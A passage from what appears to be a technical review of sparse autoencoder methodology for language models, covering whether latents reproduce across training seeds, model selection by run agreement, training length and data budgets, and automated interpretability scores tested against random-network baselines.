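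The low absorption rate may not carry over to other concepts either. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents a newer hierarchical design, still measures absorption with first letters. On the broader test by Tian and colleagues, Matryoshka latents missed more examples as the dictionary grew, as did those of other designs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't ensure that the same useful latents reappear at another sparsity level or in another training run.

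## Whether a second training run finds the same features

Most people choose a type of SAE, a width and an L0, then train one SAE with an arbitrary seed and study it. If the latents reflect the network, another seed should give much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed.

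They matched latents between the SAEs by running the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This is stricter than comparing decoder directions alone.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. The matching rule made little difference because most latents' one-to-one partners were also their nearest neighbours.

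With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. That share was still falling slowly as seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unshared latents made sense to a reader. In one run, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description got a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on fragments inside longer words. A researcher listing the legal concepts in the network could therefore get a different list by changing the seed. However, latents that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average.

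The shared fraction fell as the dictionary got wider and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. These differences help explain why Leask and colleagues, who used smaller dictionaries with ReLU latents, found matches for 94% of latents in GPT-2 small.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Similarities between those SAEs may therefore overstate how well independent runs agree.

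### Selecting by agreement before SAEs

In 2022, Conjecture hoped that agreement between runs would point to the right settings. Image researchers had already tried something similar. They wanted disentangled representations, in which each unit tracks one of the factors that produced an image, such as an object's colour, shape or position. Most used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which add noise to their internal code and penalize codes that stray from a fixed distribution.

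Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data without labels. Suppose that two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, determine each image, and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that converts them back into z₁ and z₂ before drawing will produce the same images. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair is real, and a representation that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes u₁ with u₂. The proof extends this to any independent factors with continuous distributions. A method can still succeed if its built-in biases happen to suit the data.

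"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports on more than 12,000 trained models, covering six kinds of VAE, six settings for each, 50 seeds and seven datasets. The seed and the settings mattered more than the kind of VAE. The paper found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on other datasets.

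Matthey, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, then tried selecting by agreement, largely on the same trained models. They trained many seeds at each setting and measured the similarity between every unit in one model and every unit in another. A unit scores well if it resembles exactly one unit in the other model:

score of a unit = r² / (sum of its similarities to all units in the other model)

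Here r is the largest of those similarities. A unit with similarities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.81, while one with similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25. They averaged these scores over the informative units in both models and took the median over many comparisons as the model's final score.

This method worked fairly well. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four metrics that use labels, or 0.60 for comparisons of models across settings. The four metrics had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other.

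Matthey and colleagues expected good models to agree because, according to *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018), VAEs tend to line up their units with the directions in which the data vary most locally, much as principal component analysis does. They also noted that the method can't find a single good model among bad ones, and that it often ranks a model that has learned some of the factors cleanly above one that has learned them all. Conjecture's synthetic data had a similar problem, with the highest agreement at about half the true width.

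The bias that VAEs share can also lead them to the wrong factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, slightly altered each image in two standard datasets. The factors stayed the same, but the directions of greatest local variation no longer lined up with them. The leading VAE methods then failed to separate the factors, while a different kind of method did as well as before. Zietlow and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the factors, not whether separate runs agreed. But if every run follows the same misleading directions, the runs should agree and still be wrong.

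*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still describes choosing a model without labels as an open problem.

### The case for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure how well SAE runs agree, and should try to improve it. If latents change from run to run, other people can't replicate findings about them, and someone has to redo the work of describing them after every run. They propose this measure for two dictionaries with n latents each:

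agreement = (1/n) × the largest possible value of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average similarity, ignoring sign, between the decoder columns of two training runs under the best one-to-one pairing.

SAEs have a theoretical advantage over VAEs here because they assume that few features are present at once. In the earlier example, suppose that z₂ is usually zero when z₁ is present. Describing such an input takes one active unit with z₁ and z₂ but two with u₁ and u₂, so sparsity favours the original pair. Song and colleagues draw on a theorem that makes this precise. If every activation is an exact sum of at most k dictionary columns, and different combinations of k columns never produce the same vector, then with enough suitable samples only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scaling of its columns.

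The theorem gives little assurance about real SAEs, because they never reconstruct activations exactly and the theorem requires an enormous number of samples. For d latents, it requires k × C(d, k)² samples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from d. That is 940,800 samples for 16 latents with k = 3, and about 10¹³³ for 16,384 latents with k = 20. Far fewer can be enough in practice, since Song and colleagues recovered a 16-feature dictionary from 50,000 samples.

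They used synthetic data to check whether agreement between TopK runs tracks recovery of the true features, measuring both with the same formula.

| True features | Latents | Similarity to the true dictionary | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About the same |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Agreement was a good guide when the SAE had the right width and the right k. With twice as many latents as features, the SAE still found the true directions, but agreement dropped because each run had several good candidates for the same feature. The three rows come from different datasets, so they don't show that comparing several widths on one dataset would give the highest agreement at the right width.

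Song and colleagues also recommend trying several values of k and looking for high agreement between runs. In their synthetic test of this idea, recovery was best at the true k and fell faster below it than above it. But the test measured similarity to the true dictionary, which is unknown for a real network, rather than agreement between runs.

On language models, their TopK SAEs reached 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B, the best scores from a range of k values. Latents that fired more often agreed better, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. A language model also rated how similar the descriptions of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

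The agreement of 0.80 is an average similarity, while the 30% shared is a fraction of latents, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If matched latents have a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.30, an average of 0.80 means that about 75% are matched. The remaining difference between 75% and 30% could come from the networks, the widths, the values of k or the stricter matching rule that Paulo and Belrose used.

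The two studies contradict each other about L1. Song and colleagues found the lowest agreement in their standard L1 SAEs, 0.47 for Pythia and 0.57 for Gemma. Many latents in the Pythia version rarely or never fired, which lowered the average. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each SAE type separately and didn't match sparsity. How researchers treat dead latents can affect such comparisons. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) applies the rule from Paulo and Belrose but filters out latents whose encoder and decoder directions barely align.

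### Agreement that comes from the training method

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured agreement for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2, took one as a reference, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar latent:

reappearance rate = (runs with a latent at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

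They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of runs. They compared several types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
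| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose on L1. They also show that choosing by agreement would favour L1, which had the worst reconstruction in the table, and, among TopK SAEs, the smallest k. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that stability also fell as k rose in Pythia-70M. About 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Dead latents don't fully explain the drop at k = 256, because only about 16% of the latents that fired were stable.

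Preferring small k is risky if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right about L0. In their two-feature example, blending the features lowers the error, and the best blend doesn't depend on the starting weights, so every run would be pushed towards the same wrong latent. Absorption could also make runs agree, since the sparsity penalty favours the same gaps in general latents in every run.

The settings Song and colleagues chose fit this concern. For Pythia-160M, agreement was highest at k = 20, the smallest of the six values they tried. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was highest at k = 80, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend about 200 for the same layer and a dictionary half as wide. The two criteria can't both be right about that layer. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that every run has found the same incomplete set of features.

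Still, agreement depends partly on the network, not only on the training method. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable latents fell sharply. But agreement can't show that each stable latent corresponds to a feature.

### Disagreement within a shared subspace

A latent that does not reappear in a second training run might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for differences between stable and unstable latents that would help distinguish these two cases.

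Switching off random groups of stable latents reduced explained variance and worsened GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off random groups of unstable latents, even though the unstable groups were four times as large to compensate for firing less often. Losing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and only modestly worsened the predictions.

The two groups also responded to different kinds of text. Typical descriptions of unstable latents were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5, given only the descriptions, sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

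The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and roughly the same dimensions came up in every run. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. This suggests that each run finds the same region of activation space but divides it into latents differently, just as people can describe the same plane using different pairs of axes.

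Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by building a synthetic example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true features. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was much more consistent across runs than chance would predict.

In GPT-2 the region is much larger than a plane. By an entropy-based measure, the unstable latents occupied about 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for stable latents. Two random 500-dimensional subspaces would overlap heavily there, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared region. Better evidence is that one run's main directions accounted for a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains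 every unstable latent.

If runs can divide a region differently, latents from two runs might also match by coincidence, because they happen to point in roughly the same direction. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched latents fired. Stable latents and their partners fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-closest latent in the other run. The matches were therefore not arbitrary, although this doesn't show that matched latents have the same effect on the network's output.

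### What one run can support

Some claims don't require a second run. If a latent fires on text about a particular bridge, and strengthening it makes the model talk about that bridge, both facts stay true whatever another seed produces. But the effects of width already made it risky to conclude that the network has a separate unit for the bridge, or that it lacks one for something missing from the dictionary. Seed dependence adds to that risk. Feature counts are unreliable for the same reason. Paulo and Belrose, like Barez and colleagues, advise treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activations.

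One rerun is much better at confirming that a latent is reproducible than at ruling it out. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 10% of latents were unstable, and an unstable latent has at most a 5% chance of finding a match in any given run. Since 75% of all latents find one, the unstable share among those that match is at most

0.10 × 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 0.7%

Of the 25% of latents that don't match, fewer than 40% are unstable. Most of the others reappear in some runs but not all, so a researcher who discarded every latent that failed to match once would lose many that usually come back. The percentages would differ for another SAE, but the same calculation applies.

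It may be possible to estimate stability without a rerun. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six statistics from a single SAE, such as how strongly a latent fires. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Fitting the classifier still requires training several SAEs. One fitted on Pythia-70M worked on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the statistics.

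Most of this evidence comes from runs that differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training data in the same order, which probably makes runs agree more. A rerun that also shuffles the data would be a harder test.

Extra runs can also help build a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. During that training, though, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often across runs, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

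## When to stop training

Latents keep changing for as long as an SAE trains, so the stopping point affects which latents a researcher studies. The usual rule in machine learning is to stop when the loss on held-out data stops improving. For an SAE, this rule only identifies when reconstruction has stopped improving.

The dictionary may keep changing after explained variance levels off. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) includes a training log for a TopK SAE on a video model. Between the third and tenth epochs, explained variance rose only from 0.708 to 0.712, while the number of different latents that fired during an average clip fell from 1,312 to 1,162, although L0 stayed at 32. The log doesn't show whether the later dictionary was better.

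The rule also needs a tolerance, and nothing about the latents determines which one is right. In this log, someone willing to lose 0.005 of explained variance would stop after the third epoch, while someone willing to lose only 0.001 would stop after the seventh.

### Lowest error for the compute, or convergence

Gao and colleagues described two targets in 2024. One is to reach the lowest error for a given amount of compute, even if the SAE is still improving. The other is to fix the width and train until the error has almost stopped falling, however much compute that takes.

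"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" questions training only to the lowest reconstruction error for a given compute budget, because errors aren't comparable between autoencoders of different widths. It doesn't recommend training to full convergence either, and says the ideal number of training tokens would be somewhere between the two.

Larger dictionaries need more training tokens to converge. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed rose roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so a dictionary 16 times wider needed about six times as many tokens. With k fixed, each latent in the wider dictionary would then fire about 38% as many times over the course of training as one in the narrower dictionary. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually get almost no training signal.

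A practitioner also has to choose before training whether to aim for convergence or for the best SAE at a given amount of compute. The best learning rate for convergence was about a quarter of the best one for the compute target, so stopping a convergence run early doesn't give the best SAE for the compute used.

Both targets are defined by reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues also evaluated the latents themselves and found that, in several GPT-4 SAEs, the best single latent for each labelled concept kept getting better at predicting it throughout training. This favours longer training, at least for labelled concepts.

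### More steps or more data

Training for longer usually means both more steps and more data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated the two in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* by storing a fixed set of activations and replaying it. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, and counted every activation shown to the SAE, including repeats, towards the training budget.

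| Width | Best explained variance, 128 million shown | 640 million shown | 1.28 billion shown | Different activations needed at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 20 million |
| 32k | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 40 million |
| 64k | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 80 million |
| 128k | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 160 million |

The last column gives the smallest tested set that scored within 0.005 of the best. At a width of 16k, an SAE trained on the same 20 million activations 64 times did almost as well as one trained on new activations throughout. The narrowest SAE had nearly stopped improving by 640 million activations, but the widest had not, so one stopping point won't suit every width.

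An SAE can't learn a feature that is missing from the stored activations, however many times training replays them. If tokens were independent, a feature with probability p would be missing from a set of U activations with probability (1 − p)ᵁ. With 20 million activations, a feature present on one token in ten million would appear twice on average and have about a 14% chance of being missing. Missing a feature this rare would barely change explained variance.

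Koriagin and colleagues ran other evaluations on 24 of these SAEs. Sparse probing results hardly changed with the amount of stored data. Absorption got worse with more data at widths of 32k and 64k.

### Five million activations or five hundred million

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the amount of training data more broadly, using three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and four types of SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka). As each language model processed web text, the researchers kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of its activations, giving training sets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations. The SAEs trained on all 500 million served as the reference.

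They say they held the number of training steps fixed, so the study is about the amount of data, not how long to train. But they also say they used each activation once, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of steps. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000.

The results suggest the small-budget SAEs trained for more than 2,400 steps. The sparsity penalty in the ReLU SAEs took 5,000 steps to reach full strength. In the 16k dictionaries for Gemma with the strongest penalty, L0 was 83 after training on 5 million activations and 84 after 500 million. If training had ended with the penalty at half strength, L0 should have been nearer 270, the value for an SAE trained with half the penalty. Unless the researchers shortened the penalty's build-up, they must have reused activations or made the batches smaller.

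They ran eight evaluations from SAEBench. The scores below are for one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, with 16k latents and k = 80. Higher is better in every row, and the best score is in the last column.

| Evaluation | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 500M |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 | 25M |
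| Freedom from absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 | 50M |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 | 50M |
| SCR: removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 | 25M |
| TPP: disrupting one class without affecting others | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 50M |
| RAVEL: changing one fact about something without changing others | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 | 50M |
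| Unlearning: suppressing knowledge of one subject | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 25M |

Loss recovered is the only score that is best at the full budget of 500 million, and it is nearly as good at 25 million. Many of the other differences are probably noise. Chanin estimates that rerunning the evaluation could by itself explain the interpretability gap between 50 and 500 million.

Averages over several SAEs are more reliable. Across the 12 ReLU SAEs for Gemma, the average absorption score was 0.098 better with 5 million activations than with 500 million, and 0.030 better with 50 million. But interpretability scores were 0.020 lower at 5 million.

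An SAE trained on little data may have less absorption only because, like a narrow dictionary, it hasn't learned many of the specific latents that cause it. Lower absorption therefore probably doesn't mean that less data gives a cleaner dictionary, and choosing the training budget by absorption alone could favor a dictionary that lacks those latents.

### Whether the latents have settled

Ghosh and colleagues also matched the latents in each smaller-budget SAE to those in the 500-million reference. They used the strict rule from Paulo and Belrose, which requires a close match in both the encoder and decoder directions.

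| Language model and SAE type | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

After training on 50 million activations, an SAE can reconstruct Gemma's activations almost as well as the reference, while fewer than a third of its latents closely match the reference's. A researcher could stop there if they only need reconstructions, but has much less reason to if they plan to publish a claim about a particular latent.

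However, two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations with different seeds might also disagree about many latents, so the 29% shouldn't be compared with 100%. Some of the missing matches may come from seed dependence, which more data might not remove. Ghosh and colleagues did not train a second reference SAE to measure this.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a weaker kind of agreement, in which the encoder and decoder match a latent to the same partner. Even at 5 million activations, this was true of 67% of the latents in the Gemma BatchTopK SAE. They take this as a sign that recognizable counterparts appear early. But in one such pair from the ReLU SAEs, one latent responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting.

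Those two latents also have the same index, 2782, in their respective SAEs, and the pair in another of the three published examples shares an index too. With thousands of latents, this would almost never happen by chance, so the two SAEs probably started from the same random weights. Some counterparts may therefore match because of those starting weights, and be little evidence of what either SAE learned.

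### What more data can guarantee

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when less data should give the same dictionary. Suppose one SAE trains on N activations and another on a random share q of them, such as 5%. The theorem states that, for any fixed q,

distance between the two dictionaries → 0 as N → ∞

where the distance allows for the latents being in a different order. It requires four conditions:

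- Both SAEs have the same design and minimize the same loss on the same mix of activations.
- As the samples grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations, for every SAE that training could produce.
- Training gets close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All SAEs with the lowest possible loss on the full distribution have the same latents, apart from their order, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

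A researcher can design the loss to meet the condition about it, and sampling at random from a large supply of text helps meet the condition about averages. Getting close to the lowest loss is less certain because gradient descent can get stuck, though a better training method might help.

The last condition is identifiability, which no training method can supply because it depends on the activations and the loss. If several features lie in one plane, as in the synthetic example by Gerasimov and colleagues, more data would determine the plane more precisely but still wouldn't show which set of latents to prefer. Real SAEs learn such different latents from different seeds that we can't simply assume identifiability.

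Even if all four conditions held, the theorem would guarantee only that both runs learn the same features, not that those features are correct. If L0 is too low, both runs could learn the same blended features.

The experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the theorem describes what happens as N grows with q fixed, but Ghosh and colleagues kept N at 500 million and varied q. The rising match rates would be expected if every latent were identifiable, but also if only some were and those took a lot of data to settle.

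### Choosing which activations to keep

Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations for diversity. Their method, farthest-point sampling, repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. It raised interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons with random samples of the same size, but worsened reconstruction. For the BatchTopK SAE in the table of evaluations, it raised interpretability at 50 million activations from 0.835 to 0.853, above the reference's 0.821, but lowered loss recovered from 0.985 to 0.979.

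The method tends to select unusually large activations. At 5 million, the selected Gemma activations were 29% longer on average than the full set. This seems to have reduced the number of active latents on ordinary text. The BatchTopK SAE with a target of 80 had 51 when trained on diverse activations and 80 when trained on random ones. The SAE had learned its threshold from large activations, so fewer latents reached it on smaller ones.

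Sparser SAEs, meaning those with lower L0, usually reconstruct worse, but in these experiments they tended to get higher interpretability scores. Diversity may therefore have helped partly by making the SAEs sparser. Comparing SAEs with the same measured L0 would show how much of the effect remains.

### Checkpoints from a single run

Chanin followed individual runs over time, which is closer to the choice a practitioner faces when picking a checkpoint after training. The experiment used four SAEs with 32,768 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b: BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with k = 50 and k = 100. Each SAE was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 checkpoints from the untrained SAE to the final one.

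Scores for reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretability improved throughout training for all four SAEs, as did one of the RAVEL scores. SCR and TPP often fell. Both involve switching off the N latents most closely linked to a concept, and whether they rose or fell depended on N.

Chanin fitted a straight line to each score from 100 million tokens onward. The brackets below show the total change along that line, which is its slope multiplied by the remaining 1.4 billion tokens. Someone choosing by the fitted line would take the final checkpoint if the line rose and the one at 100 million tokens if it fell.

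| Criterion | BatchTopK, k = 50 | BatchTopK, k = 100 | Matryoshka, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, sparse probing or interpretability | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| SCR, N = 10 | 100 million (−0.091) | 100 million (−0.046) | 1.5 billion (+0.007) |
| SCR, N = 500 | 100 million (−0.053) | 100 million (−0.084) | 100 million (−0.092) |
| TPP, N = 10 | 1.5 billion (+0.014) | 1.5 billion (+0.039) | 1.5 billion (+0.035) |
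| TPP, N = 20 | 100 million (−0.024) | 1.5 billion (+0.020) | 1.5 billion (+0.003) |
| TPP, N = 500 | 100 million (−0.042) | 100 million (−0.087) | 100 million (−0.036) |

A line is always highest at one end, but the real scores could peak somewhere in between. Even so, a researcher choosing checkpoints by SCR with N = 10, the standard setting, would probably discard most of the training of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma scored 0.055 higher on SCR with 5 million activations than with 500 million, although an average over four SAEs could easily differ by that much by chance.

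Chanin blames the decline on the metrics because he assumes that a good metric should rise as an SAE trains. That assumption isn't entirely safe, since absorption can get worse with more data. But SCR with large N also ranked SAEs in roughly the wrong order on synthetic data with known features, so the metric is the more likely cause.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about whether a shorter run would have been good enough. Chanin lowered the learning rate over the last 300 million tokens, so the final checkpoints benefited from that as well as from more training. An SAE planned to finish at 600 million tokens would also have had its learning rate lowered before the end, but the 600-million-token checkpoint from this run did not. A fair comparison of training lengths would need a separate run for each length, with the learning rate lowered at the end of each run.

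## Interpretability scores tested against random baselines

People want latents they can understand, so an obvious way to choose a dictionary is by scoring how understandable its latents are. Researchers first scored latents by hand and later used language models. To find out what the scores measure, they also applied the scoring to untrained networks and to SAEs with random parts.

### Human ratings

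*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared Gated SAEs with ordinary L1 SAEs. The Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, and the team wanted to know whether the Gated SAEs' latents were as easy to interpret.

The raters were authors of the paper or colleagues who had interpreted latents before. They saw latents in random order, without knowing which type of SAE each came from. For each one, they looked for an explanation of when it fired, especially when it fired strongly, and rated it interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0).

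| | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 | 7 |
| Latents rated | 150 | 192 |
| Latents rated per SAE | 5 | 8 |
| Interval for the Gated SAEs' lead | −0.07 to 0.33 | −0.04 to 0.29 |

Overall, the Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher, with an interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. The team concluded that the two types were similarly interpretable.

The study could have missed a modest difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of about 0.16 to 0.20 points. This estimate is a range because the paper calls the overall interval a 90% interval in one place and a 95% interval in another. Detecting a lead half that size would take about four times as many ratings. Choosing between two particular SAEs would be even harder, since the raters saw only five or eight latents from each.

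### What the automated score misses

Language models can rate far more latents than people can. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score as SAEBench, in which a judge predicts when a latent fires from a written description, but with a more balanced test. They scored 200 live latents from each SAE on 100 passages per latent. The latent fired at varying strengths on 50 passages and didn't fire on the other 50, which they chose at random. Guessing therefore scores 0.5, whereas always answering "no" can score 0.71 in the SAEBench version, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

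Neither version reliably detects a latent that often stays silent when its concept is present. Suppose a latent fires on only 20% of passages about chess, and one passage in a thousand is about chess. All 50 activating passages are about chess, so the judge gets them right. The judge goes wrong only on chess passages among the 50 silent ones, and the expected number of those is

50 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.04

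The latent would score almost 1.0 while missing 80% of the passages about chess.

Tian and colleagues tested latents on newly written passages. Of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 23 fired on no more than a fifth of the passages. The correlation between interpretability scores and firing on new passages was only 0.24. Some latents had low scores but fired reliably. Most of these looked interpretable when the researchers inspected them, so the low scores were mainly noise in the automated evaluation.

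The two measures can also rank dictionaries differently. Wider dictionaries tend to get higher interpretability scores, but their latents miss more examples. At a fixed width, latents missed fewer examples when L0 was higher, while OpenAI's explainability scores were generally better when L0 was lower.

### SAEs trained on random networks

If a high score shows that an SAE has found something the network learned, scores should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the normal models and on four altered versions:

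| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | All the weights, redrawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | All the weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens |
| Step 0 | All the weights, as they were before Pythia's training began |
| Control | The input only: a token gets a new random vector each time it appears |

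The study scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly with a test called fuzzing, in which a judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activated the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random networks.

One latent from the random networks fired on the word "papers", another on "small" and another on "tasks". A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token. A description of such a latent predicts its firing well. In the control, tokens have no consistent vectors, so the descriptions fail to predict firing.

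Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens:

token entropy = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, measured on its strongest examples. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Only the trained networks had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, meaning that they responded to many different tokens in a way that a description could capture.

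Entropy alone would be a bad way to choose a dictionary, because it was also high for the control, whose latents made no sense. It is more useful alongside the interpretability score.

One objection to random networks as a baseline is that they may preserve real structure from the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The output is

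Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

A random network's activations may be a sparse sum of the input's features along new directions. An SAE could then correctly recover those features even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also found that the outputs of small random networks looked fairly sparse even when the synthetic inputs had no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some of the sparsity too. The paper leaves open which explanation matters more.

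A description such as "fires on 'papers'" can be accurate without showing that training produced the latent. Heap and colleagues' result is about average scores, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. The result also depends on the network. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest Pythia model, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap in a one-layer model in 2023.

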